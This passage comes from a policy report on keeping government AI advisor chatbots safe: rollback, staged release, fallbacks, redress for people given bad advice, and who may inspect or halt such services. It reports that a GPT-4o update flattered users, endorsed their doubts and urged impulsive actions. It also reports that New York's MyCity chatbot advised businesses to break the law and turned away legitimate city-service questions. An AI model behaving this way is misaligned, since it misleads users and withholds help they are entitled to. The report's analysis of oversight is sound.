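| Change the system prompt | Operator | Minutes to edit, hours to test | Answers on any subject |
| Close a topic | Operator | Minutes to hours | Harmless questions on nearby subjects |
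| Restore an earlier model | Operator, if a supplier still runs that model | Hours to a day or more | Instructions written for the newer model |
| Switch the service off | Operator, or an authority with the legal power | Minutes | All the good advice |

The milder responses work only if the operator knows the cause. Rewriting the page on appeals won't fix the advice if the page was correct and the model left out the deadline. An operator who doesn't know the cause yet can close the topic, investigate, and reopen it once a milder repair has passed its tests.

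According to DSIT, GOV.UK's software sends every new or edited page to GOV.UK Chat's search index, so a correction should reach the chatbot's users soon after a department publishes it. But America.gov can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Its engineers have to correct the source before they clear the stored answers. Otherwise, the service could store the wrong answer again before the correction arrives. GOV.UK Chat also shows people their past conversations, so someone may reread the old answer weeks later and miss a deadline.

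Changing the system prompt is quick but affects answers on every subject. For example, an instruction to always state the deadline might lead the model to invent one for a benefit that has none.

Closing a topic depends on software identifying which questions belong to it. If the topic is benefit appeals, a filter that looks for the word "appeal" would block a parent appealing for a school place but miss a claimant who writes "they stopped my money".

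### Why the earlier model may be gone

An operator that rents a model can restore an earlier one only while a supplier still runs it. GOV.UK Chat's test version, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4 through Amazon's Bedrock platform. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, lists the model's end of life as 14 October 2026, and requests to the model now fail. The Government Digital Service (GDS) can therefore no longer return to the model it tested in autumn 2025 by changing a setting.

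Developers retire old models to free computers for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice and shows that the company retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own platforms in June 2026, 62 days after the announcement. Anthropic preserves the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make past models available again someday, but for now ordinary customers can't use them.

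An agency can also lose access to an old model before the notice period ends. For models launched since September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets notice of six months in most cases and 45 days in others. During that time, a customer that hasn't used the old model for 15 days may lose access to it. An agency that keeps the old model as a spare after moving to a new one could therefore lose it in about two weeks. Sending the spare a few test questions every day should prevent this, and would also show whether it still works.

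For models launched earlier, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* commits Amazon to keep each one available for at least 12 months, and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted almost 17. That is plenty of time to reverse a bad update, but not enough to rerun a pension question that somebody asked two years ago.

Even if the earlier model is still available, the rest of the service will have changed since it was in use. Staff may have rewritten the prompt and filters to suit the newer model. Some newer Claude models also reject *temperature*, a setting in older software that controls how random the choice of words is. GOV.UK Chat's search index also depends on a particular embedding model, and returning to an earlier one would mean recalculating the numbers that represent each section of text. DSIT counts roughly 700,000 sections from about 100,000 pages. Restoring an old copy of the whole index would be faster,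 but it would also restore outdated information, such as last year's payment rates.

To be able to roll back, an operator has to save dated copies of the prompt, filters and search settings, and practise restoring them with current documents. It could also negotiate longer access to a model, since Amazon's policy allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's provider. Or it could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on government computers. No supplier could then retire the model, but the government would have to secure and maintain it.

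### Giving an update to a few people first

In a *staged release*, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access only if checks pass. GDS has described its plan for GOV.UK Chat as "rolling out in stages", according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*. One stage was a four-week test for at most 2,000 people. Early stages reveal most about popular subjects. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that after the quiet release of March 2026, demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

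Staging a release slows the harm from a faulty update, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before the operator acts if the operator waits for a fixed number of reports. Suppose a national advisor has 50 million users who each ask one question a week, and an update makes one answer in 10,000 harmful. At full release, the update harms about 714 people a day. If 2% of them report the harm and the operator acts after 20 reports, 1,000 people will have been harmed by then. If only 1% of users have the update, that number is the same, but the reports take 140 days to arrive instead of 1.4.

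The benefit of staging comes after the alarm. Suppose the operator needs another five days to find the cause and stop the bad answers. In the last row of the table, staff also read 1,000 random answers from the new version each day.

| | Everyone has the update | 1% of users have it |
|---|---|---|
| Days until 20 reports | 1.4 | 140 |
| People harmed by then | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People harmed in the next five days | 3,570 | 36 |
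| Total, relying on reports | About 4,570 | About 1,036 |
| Total, if staff also read answers | About 4,570 | About 107 |

The staff find a harmful answer after about ten days on average, whatever the size of the release. At the 1% stage, the update has harmed about 71 people by then, and it harms 36 more before the operator stops it. At full release, the reports usually arrive first, so the staff's reading makes little difference. This assumes that the staff recognise the harmful answer and that finding one is enough to halt the update.

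Relying on reports is more dangerous than the table shows, because operators are unlikely to hold an update at 1% for 140 days. In one week at that stage, the update harms about 50 people, and one of them reports it. An operator who sees a single report will probably widen the release and expose everyone to the fault. If one answer in 100 were harmful, the 20 reports would arrive in 1.4 days even at the 1% stage. Staging without active testing therefore protects people mainly from common and obvious faults.

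The 2% reporting rate is an assumption, and testing matters more if the real rate is lower. If only one in 500 harmed people reports the problem, 10,000 people will be harmed before their reports trigger the alarm. The first reports of bad advice about seed or pensions may arrive long after the trial stage has ended.

Choosing the first users at random is safer than relying on volunteers, because volunteers with new phones will not reveal how the update handles callers on a poor line. Adding extra speakers of a minority language would give better evidence of how the update works in that language, but it would also expose that group to more of the risk.

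Releasing a repair in stages leaves most people with the old fault for longer. An operator might reasonably release a correction to a medicine dose to everyone within an hour, but roll out a change in the advisor's tone over two weeks.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This was an alignment failure, since the model pursued people's approval at the expense of what they needed. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

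OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. But people often enjoy flattery, so a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and went ahead because the trial users had responded well. It had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. A government that chose between versions by satisfaction scores could make the same mistake.

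The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back on Tuesday while paying users were still waiting.

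Using the prompt as a stopgap was sensible, and a government could do the same with its advisor while preparing a slower repair. But OpenAI had the advantage of controlling both versions of the model, so it didn't have to ask a supplier for the old one. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour such as flattery even when the measurements look good. In its account, OpenAI does not mention trying to contact people who had acted on the model's encouragement.

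### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed them. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines and other essential services.

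Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update protected computers that had not received it but did nothing for those that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* says the repair involved starting each machine in a restricted mode and deleting the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

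CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a file of detection rules, which CrowdStrike classed as content and released without those stages. The rules required 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so neither the tests nor several previous updates had exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike then began releasing content in stages too, waiting at each one to gather evidence.

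A government advisor could easily have the same gap. Its operator may test a new model for weeks while departments edit thousands of pages that go straight into the search index. A wrong income limit on a popular page would then reach everyone at once, even if the operator had carefully rolled out the model in stages. Whenever a page that many answers rely on changes, the operator could automatically ask the chatbot a few standard questions and have someone review any large differences in its answers. This would be better than delaying every edit, which would also delay corrections.

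Every victim of CrowdStrike's fault noticed it immediately, whereas 78 minutes of bad advice would probably pass without a single complaint.

### How New York kept a faulty chatbot for 22 months

New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners understand local rules. The city left it online for almost two years after journalists found that it was advising businesses to break the law.

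| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The city launches the chatbot |
| 29 March 2024 | The Markup and THE CITY publish examples of illegal advice |
| 2 April 2024 | Mayor Eric Adams confirms that it will stay online |
| March 2025 | The city extends it from business rules to general city services |
| 30 December 2025 | The city comptroller's audit finds inconsistent and inaccurate answers |
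| January 2026 | A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, plans to close it |
| 4 February 2026 | The Markup reports that the city has taken it down |

New York City's chatbot had wrongly said that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported that the city still had it on an official website days after the errors became public. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes a new notice that warned people not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could give professional business advice, it answered yes.

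The city also improved some answers and appeared to restrict the subjects the chatbot would discuss. The restriction may itself have caused damage. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot turned away questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance because it was limited to city government topics, even though all three are city government topics. In one case the chatbot refused a question, then answered it in detail when the auditors repeated it word for word. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

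The officials running the chatbot claimed it was more than 95% accurate, but they divided by the number of answers they had recorded. The auditors divided by the number of questions people asked and got weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7%. Officials also pointed out that only about 2% of responses drew negative feedback, but that figure treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative.

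That 2% is the share of all answers that drew complaints, so it isn't comparable to the similar reporting rate in the staged-release example. If 10% of the answers were bad and all 50 complaints were about them, nearly a quarter of the people who got bad answers complained. Many of those answers were probably obvious refusals. An employer who got a plausible answer saying they could keep the tips had no reason to press the button.

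New York City finally closed its chatbot to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the mayor called it "functionally unusable" and named cutting it as a possible way to help close a large budget gap. An adviser who had noticed the earlier news coverage suggested the cut. The city then posted a notice on the chatbot's page saying that the test had ended and directing visitors to the main city website.

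New York left its AI service online in April 2024 on the grounds that real use would reveal faults and staff would fix them. That can be reasonable for a trial with informed volunteers and a deadline for the service to improve or close. But New York opened its trial to the whole public, set no such deadline as far as is known, and expanded the range of topics before the answers were reliable.

### Where people turn when the service stops

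A *fallback* is the help people get while the advisor is unavailable. For most government services, it will be a telephone line. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), the British government's announcement of GOV.UK Chat's launch, promises that helplines will remain for people who need them. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that officials there similarly do not regard their chatbot as a replacement for helplines or staff. The helplines' capacity matters on the day of a withdrawal, but neither statement specifies how many calls they must be able to take.

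According to Trendall, the busiest British call centres receive around 100,000 calls a day, up to half of them suitable for a chatbot. If a chatbot took over 50,000 calls a day and the agency then cut its staff until they could answer 55,000, the staff could handle the remaining calls and roughly 5,000 more a day.

If the agency has to switch the chatbot off, 100,000 people ring and 45,000 don't get through. If half of those who fail try again the next day, within a week or so the agency will be receiving about 145,000 calls a day and answering 38% of them. To answer everyone from the start, it would need another 1,125 trained staff, each taking 40 calls a day. It would also hear from people who never used to ring, including users worried about the advice they had already received.

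So the better the chatbot worked before it failed, the harder it is to replace. Keeping all 1,125 people in reserve would cost most of what the agency saved by cutting its staff. It would be cheaper to keep a smaller number who normally process claims or review conversations and can answer phones when needed. The agency could limit the line to urgent matters, such as a deadline that expires this week, and offer to call other people back.

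Closing one topic puts much less pressure on the phone line. If the faulty topic accounts for 4% of the questions people used to phone in, 2,000 more people call each day, which is within the line's spare capacity of 5,000. An agency can therefore calculate in advance which topics it could close without overloading the line.

The operator could fall back on ordinary search on its website, which works well for people who can read and navigate the pages. It does little for a farmer who called the advisor because they could not use the website. For that caller, a recorded message with the correct seed dose or the date of the next forecast may be the best substitute available at short notice.

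### When withdrawal does more harm than the fault

Switching off an advisor also takes away its correct answers. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a service with 50 million users, one answer in 100 saves someone £20 and one in 10,000 costs someone £500. The good answers are then worth about £1.43 million a day, and the bad ones cost about £357,000. If people have nowhere else to ask, switching off the service makes them worse off by more than £1 million a day.

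If telephone lines and the website can provide 80% of the benefit, the loss from switching off falls to about £286,000 a day. That is less than the cost of the fault, so withdrawal becomes the better choice. Without such a fallback, an agency may have to leave a known fault running because switching off would be worse, so it should count this cost before it closes any telephone lines.

A narrow response can avoid much of the conflict. If all the harmful answers concern a topic that accounts for 2% of both the questions and the benefit, closing that topic loses about £29,000 of benefit a day and prevents the whole £357,000 of harm. But the operator has to know where the fault is, and in the first hours it may have only a few reports that seem unrelated, as Anthropic did with its routing fault.

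Adding up the cost in pounds also ignores who is harmed. A fault that affects only people who work abroad may never cost enough in total to justify withdrawing a service for millions. The operator can still warn that group prominently and send them to a human adviser. Some harms should also count for more than their monetary cost. The harm from a missed heart attack is irreversible, whereas most people who can't get an answer about driving licences today can ask again next week. A short withdrawal while staff investigate is therefore easier to defend for advice about medicine doses than for advice about licences.

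The people who decide whether to withdraw a faulty advisor are often the ones who promoted it. At a panel in March 2024, one of the MyCity chatbot's developers praised a city commissioner's team for always asking how to "get to yes". After the chatbot's errors became public, Mayor Adams was still predicting that it would be the best in the world. An operator can reduce the pressure to keep a faulty service running if it writes down beforehand which findings require closing a topic or stopping the service, and assigns a named official who didn't build the advisor to apply those rules. Rules set in advance will sometimes lead to an unnecessary closure, but they make 22 months of debate much less likely.

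### Helping the people who acted on bad advice

Rolling back a faulty version corrects future answers, but it doesn't restore payments people have already missed. Once chatbots submit forms, a rollback also won't withdraw the ones they have already sent. To repair the damage, somebody has to trace the people affected, tell them what went wrong, reopen any deadlines they missed, and compensate them for losses that a late claim can't recover.

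Tracing the people affected begins with the stored conversations, if there are any. Staff could put the old questions to the corrected version and look for answers that differ in substance. Suppose 50 million questions in one week produced 5,000 harmful answers, and the comparison catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the good answers. Searching everything would identify 4,500 people who need help, along with about 500,000 who don't. Identifying the cause of the fault helps with the repair as well as the rollback, because it can narrow this search. If investigators know that the fault was confined to 200,000 questions about one benefit, they can search only those and still find the 4,500, with fewer than 2,000 false alarms.

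Some people harmed by a faulty advisor never used it. When the MyCity chatbot told an employer that taking tips was legal, the workers lost the money, and when it misinformed a landlord, a tenant with a voucher may have lost a home. More than 19,000 people had put questions to the chatbot by September 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity Business portal* (2024), but a list of users would not include these workers and tenants. The city could have sent the correct rules to the employers and landlords and publicised workers' right to recover their tips. It does not appear to have done either when it closed the service.

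A notice to users that reads "our advice on leaving a violent partner was wrong" could put someone in danger if the partner sees the phone. In its privacy notice for the October 2025 test of GOV.UK Chat, DSIT already suggests that people who share devices may want to clear their conversation history. It would be safer to tell users only that a correction is available and require them to sign in to read it. Older callers may need a phone call, and people who used an anonymous service can learn about the mistake only from public announcements.

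The operator usually can't extend a deadline that someone has missed. GDS runs GOV.UK Chat, but the tax authority decides whether to accept a late tax claim, and Parliament may have fixed the time limit. Before the launch, departments could agree to accept late claims from anyone whose question fell within a confirmed fault, without making each person prove that the chatbot caused the delay. Where departments lack the power to do this, they could ask Parliament for it. A few people would get extra time they didn't need, but their claims would still have to meet the ordinary conditions.

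Paying compensation is more difficult because some losses aren't tied to a benefit claim. A claimant may have borrowed at high interest or paid a lawyer for a document nobody required. DSIT's terms for the October 2025 test state that users are "responsible for checking the accuracy" of the answers. An agency could cite this wording when refusing to pay, but the terms don't prevent a government from paying voluntarily. A fixed sum for everyone in a confirmed group would be quick and would spare people another form. But it would overpay some people and underpay the worst affected, who would need the option of an individual assessment.

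### The records that repair requires

To trace the people who used a faulty version, an operator needs a record of each question and answer, the date, the version of the prompt, documents and model in use, and a way to reach the person. GOV.UK Chat's test version came close to this. It kept conversations and details of the model's responses for 12 months, grouped by government login. The operator could probably use that login to display a correction, much as the NHS used permanent patient numbers to trace people after the QRISK2 error.

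Deleting conversations quickly protects people from misuse of the records but can make repair impossible. In the staged release that relied on reports, 1,000 people came to harm over 140 days before the alarm. If the operator deletes conversations after 30 days, it can trace only about 214 of those people. Keeping conversations for 12 months would cover all 1,000, but not someone who discovers a pension mistake two years later. When a serious fault comes to light, the operator should immediately suspend deletion for the affected topic, because each day of delay erases the records of more people it may need to contact.

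Other privacy rules can also make repair harder. GDS's *User support privacy notice* says that staff immediately delete sensitive details people send, such as National Insurance numbers, and can't retrieve them. This is sensible for ordinary enquiries, but a person reporting a lost benefit may have included the number so that somebody could find their claim, and would need a separate, secure way to provide it.

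An operator can choose how much to keep, and each choice allows a different kind of repair.

| What the operator keeps | Whom it can help | What the record could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about users | People who see a public notice and have their own proof | Nothing |
| A way to verify copies that users save | People who see the notice and saved a copy | Whatever is on the user's own device |
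| Topic, date and contact details | Everyone who asked about the topic | That a person asked about debt, for example |
| Full conversations linked to a login | People whose answers were wrong | Everything they typed |

For the second option, the service could give each answer a digital signature, a code that shows whether anyone has altered the text. The user would save the signed answer, and the operator would keep only dated records of its software and documents. Months later, the user could prove what the advisor told them, even though the operator never stored the conversation. This would suit America.gov, which says it doesn't save conversations. It would help organised people most, since anyone who didn't save a copy would have no proof.

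The third option works like the registration card for a car seat. A parent could leave a telephone number and ask for corrections to childcare advice for the next two years. The operator would have to warn everyone who registered for that topic, including many who had received good answers, but it wouldn't need to keep the details of the family's income. People who ask about violence, immigration or suspected fraud may decline to leave even a telephone number, and the service should still answer them.

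## Who may inspect the system and order it stopped

The operator of a government AI advisor chooses which records to keep and usually decides who else may read them. If a private company ran the service, a regulator could overrule the company. But the government runs this service, buys the model and writes the rules for both, while the supplier controls the model and can change or retire it. The minister responsible for ordering the chatbot stopped may sit in the same cabinet as the one who promoted it.

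These roles are especially close in South Korea, where the science ministry chose the three companies that will run "AI for All" and also enforces the country's AI law. If one of the services broke that law, the ministry would have to act against its own project.

### The powers an overseer needs

Suppose a claimant complains that an official chatbot gave the wrong deadline for an appeal. To find the cause, an inspector needs the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the conversation and the version of the service that the claimant used, and must be able to stop the operator from deleting any of them. The inspector also needs a right to publish without the operator's approval, because an unpublished finding helps only one person, as each of the Robodebt tribunal rulings did. If the operator refuses to stop the bad advice, someone must be able to halt it.

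| Power | Who holds it for GOV.UK Chat | Who holds it for America.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Read instructions and logs | The operator, and national auditors on request | The operator, and federal auditors on request |
| Test the public version | Anyone with the app | Anyone |
| Test an earlier version | The operator, if the supplier still runs the model | The same |
| Publish findings | Auditors, journalists and other outsiders | The same |
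| Halt the service | The operator and ministers | The operator and the White House |

The suppliers could also halt either service by cutting off access to the model, but they don't answer to the public for that choice. Britain's data protection regulator can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully. Giving someone a wrong deadline doesn't normally break data protection law, so that power would seldom help with such errors.

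### When a chatbot is high-risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A chatbot that only explains the rules is almost certainly not high-risk, but it must still make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

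A chatbot that asks about someone's income and replies "you don't qualify" is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define evaluating eligibility as "evaluating and deciding on the possibility" of a person receiving a benefit. On a literal reading, the chatbot makes no such decision, because the person can still apply. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, includes several similar cases but no chatbot that advises citizens.

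| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim | Yes |
| Software that checks who is eligible for a health screening and invites them | Yes |
| Chatbot that sorts people in a mental health crisis by urgency | Yes |
| Software that matches people with support services and pre-fills their applications | No |
| Software that shows loan applicants how an answer may affect their chances | No |

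The last two examples suggest that an advisor for claimants would usually fall outside the high-risk rules. The same wrong statement about entitlement would then count as high-risk when an official reads it but not when the claimant does. The Commission draws this distinction because the official's decision depends on the answer. But the harm depends more on whether the reader can check the answer than on who formally decides. An official has training and colleagues to ask, while a claimant may have neither and may never apply after reading a wrong answer.

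An agency can't yet be sure of its position. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*, the final version is due by the end of 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the high-risk duties for benefit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in use by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030 regardless. A high-risk benefits chatbot that opened in November 2027 could therefore run for 32 months without meeting these duties, although changing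 its model might count as a significant change and bring the date forward.

The European Commission and national authorities split responsibility for inspection. The Commission's AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff, order the company to preserve data and appoint outside experts. But for most chatbots it has these powers only when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the model and the system built on it. If an agency builds its own chatbot on a rented model, a national authority supervises the chatbot and the Commission supervises the model. If that chatbot gave someone a wrong deadline and an investigator traced the error to the model, the investigator would have to involve both. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

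### Whether America.gov is high-impact

The main American rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its director set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), and agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow them. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as health or access to critical government services.

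It is unclear whether America.gov meets this definition. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including those affecting people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits, but only when the AI is a principal basis for an *agency's* decision or action. A widow who delays her claim because the site gave her the wrong retirement age has made her own decision. But the general definition covers effects on access to services and isn't expressly limited to agency decisions. The argument for excluding the site will be much weaker once it submits applications for people, which its operators plan for early 2027.

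The agency itself first judges whether a use is high-impact. If a use is on the list of those presumed high-impact but an official concludes that it isn't, the official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The General Services Administration does not appear to have published a determination for America.gov. It may consider the site outside the list, in which case it wouldn't need one.

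Agencies have considerable room to judge whether a use of AI is high-impact. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes screening people for federal jobs, yet FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. That may be correct, since AI can assist a decision without being its principal basis, but an outsider should check such judgements.

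If America.gov is high-impact, its operator has to:

- test it before launch, by questioning it if the supplier won't provide access to the model
- assess its likely effects and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop it review the assessment
- name an official who signs to accept the risk
- monitor it, including through periodic human review
- stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum practices.

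The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements by explaining in writing why meeting it would increase risk or seriously impede the agency's work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, so a nationwide launch is unlikely to qualify.

Everyone in this chain works for the executive branch. OMB can ask agencies to account for their high-impact AI, but the order that created America.gov also makes OMB responsible for getting agencies to join the site. Vought's memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't use it to force an agency to act. A future director could also replace it without a vote in Congress, as Vought did with the earlier memo. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' AI memos to the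 same decade of advocacy, which suggests that the basic ideas, at least, have support beyond one party.

### Britain, India and South Korea

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government bodies to publish a description of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. The record that revealed GOV.UK Chat's model and supplier is one of these descriptions. Outsiders can use it to work out what to ask about, but the standard is government policy rather than law, and publishing a description doesn't oblige anyone to monitor errors. The October 2025 record named a model that Amazon has since retired, so an old record can mislead unless the department updates it.

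India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the country's IT ministry published in November 2025, rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments. They recommend a national database of AI incidents and a group to coordinate policy across ministries. They don't give an outside body the power to stop a service like Bharat-VISTAAR.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, the science ministry can investigate violations and order companies to stop or correct them. Companies must tell people when a service uses generative AI. If the AI is "high-impact", they must also meet further requirements, such as managing risks and providing human oversight. High-impact AI includes systems that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for public services, so a chatbot that only provides information probably requires only the notice. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000,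 and the ministry promised at least a year without fines. Companies as large as SK Telecom or Kakao would probably care more about the publicity than the fine.

### Three weeks of wrong deadlines

Suppose that for three weeks an official chatbot tells people they have three months to challenge a refused benefit, when they have only 30 days. The table shows how each set of rules would apply, leaving aside general laws such as those on negligence.

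| Rules | Duty to notice | Duty to report to an overseer | Duty to tell users | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, information chatbot | None specific | None specific | None specific | Agency, or a national authority if it finds a risk to fundamental rights |
| EU, high-risk system | Agency must monitor | Yes, if the fault is a "serious incident" | No clear duty | Agency or national authority |
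| US, not high-impact | None specific | None specific | None specific | Agency or White House |
| US, high-impact | Agency must monitor | OMB can request information | No clear duty | Agency or White House |
| Britain | None in the standard | None in the standard | None in the standard | Operator or ministers |
| India | None binding in the guidelines | Voluntary | None binding in the guidelines | Ministry that runs the service |
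| South Korea, information chatbot | None specific | None specific | None specific | Company, or the science ministry if the company broke the law |

Even the EU Act, which has the strictest rules in the table, has gaps. Its definition of serious incidents includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Lawyers could argue for months about whether a missed appeal deadline qualifies. If it does, the agency that built the chatbot normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it to the national authority.

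Fifteen days to report an incident is too long for the people affected. Suppose 100 people a day ask the chatbot about the appeal deadline, each ten days after being refused and with 20 days left to appeal. If the agency discovers the fault on day 21 and tells everyone that day, all 2,100 can still appeal in time, though the first hundred have only hours. If it tells them 15 days later, 1,500 will have missed the deadline, even if the agency reported the incident on time.

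A useful law would therefore require the operator to warn users within a day or so of confirming an error about a deadline or a medicine dose, even if it does not yet know the cause. None of the regimes in the table clearly requires this.

### What an agency can put in its contract

An agency can obtain some of the powers it lacks by negotiating for them. Vought's memo advises agencies to keep rights over government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and bar vendors from using the data without permission to improve commercial products. A companion memo covers purchasing in more detail, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

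The contract for a default advisor needs to cover faults as well as data. It should require the supplier to tell the agency within a day when a fault has affected answers given to the agency's users, as Anthropic's routing fault could have done, and to give notice before changing how the model runs. The supplier should also have to keep the previous model available for a fixed period, preserve its records during an investigation, and let an outside inspector test the model and publish the results. GOV.UK Chat uses Claude through Amazon, so a promise from Amazon would be of little use unless Anthropic had made Amazon the same promise.

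A contract normally leaves enforcement to the agency, which may not want to publicise a fault in its own service. English law allows a contract to give a third party the right to enforce a term, so a British agency could give that right to an independent inspector. Large governments can probably insist on such terms, but a small country that buys a standard commercial service may have to accept the supplier's terms.

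### Four kinds of inspector

Several existing bodies already have some of the powers an overseer would need.

| Inspector | Access to records | Can publish | Can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| National auditor | By law | Yes | No |
| Medicines regulator | By law | Yes | Yes |
| Air accident investigator | By law | Yes | No |
| Assessor inside an AI company | By agreement | Yes, with some redactions | No |

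*National auditors* are the most independent of government. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only at Parliament's request. But audits are slow. The office's report on child benefit appeared months after HMRC stopped the suspensions, and New York's comptroller published the audit of the MyCity chatbot 21 months after journalists exposed its illegal advice. Auditors also can't always get the records they ask for. In 2002 a federal court dismissed a suit by the US Government Accountability Office for records of the vice president's energy task force, a discouraging precedent for anyone seeking a White House team's prompts.

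*Medicines regulators* can act faster because they can take a product out of use. Britain's MHRA had the faulty heart-risk calculator disabled within weeks of the company identifying the errors. These regulators also review many products before sale, which suits health triage better than questions about passports. Reviewing every new version would be slow, but the American regulator can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, so the maker need not apply again. An overseer of chatbots could likewise allow routine page edits but insist on reviewing a new model. But the MHRA is an agency of the health department, so it would not be fully independent when inspecting the NHS's triage tool.

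Under international rules, air accident investigators look for causes solely to prevent further accidents, not to punish anyone. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board makes recommendations, and the transportation department has to respond within 90 days. People suing for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence. A similar rule for a government advisor would make it easier for its staff to admit a mistake, such as an untested change to a prompt. It would be sensible to make an exception so that people could use the findings to reopen a missed deadline.

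Aviation also shows the value of giving more than one authority the power to order a halt. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, in March 2019. European regulators followed a day later, and the United States, where Boeing is based, a day after that. No foreign regulator can stop a national chatbot, so a domestic overseer has to be willing to act alone.

Assessors inside AI companies have the best view of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes how the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, under which it can redact confidential information and request delays. METR and Redwood Research have tested OpenAI's internal monitoring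 and found that it didn't cover the company's reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards.

These assessors work by agreement with the company and can't order anything stopped. They also examine the developer, not the agency, which is responsible for problems such as a slanted system prompt or an outdated page. A British overseer could learn something from their work about the model behind GOV.UK Chat, but these agreements don't extend to Google or xAI, whose models America.gov uses.

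One workable option is to give all these powers to a small technical unit within the national audit office. The unit could test any version of the system still available, publish its findings, and order the operator to preserve records immediately. It could also stop the system from advising on a single topic for up to a week, and the operator could appeal to a judge within a day. The unit would need a judge's approval before closing the whole service, because many users may have nobody else to ask.

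### Objections to an independent overseer

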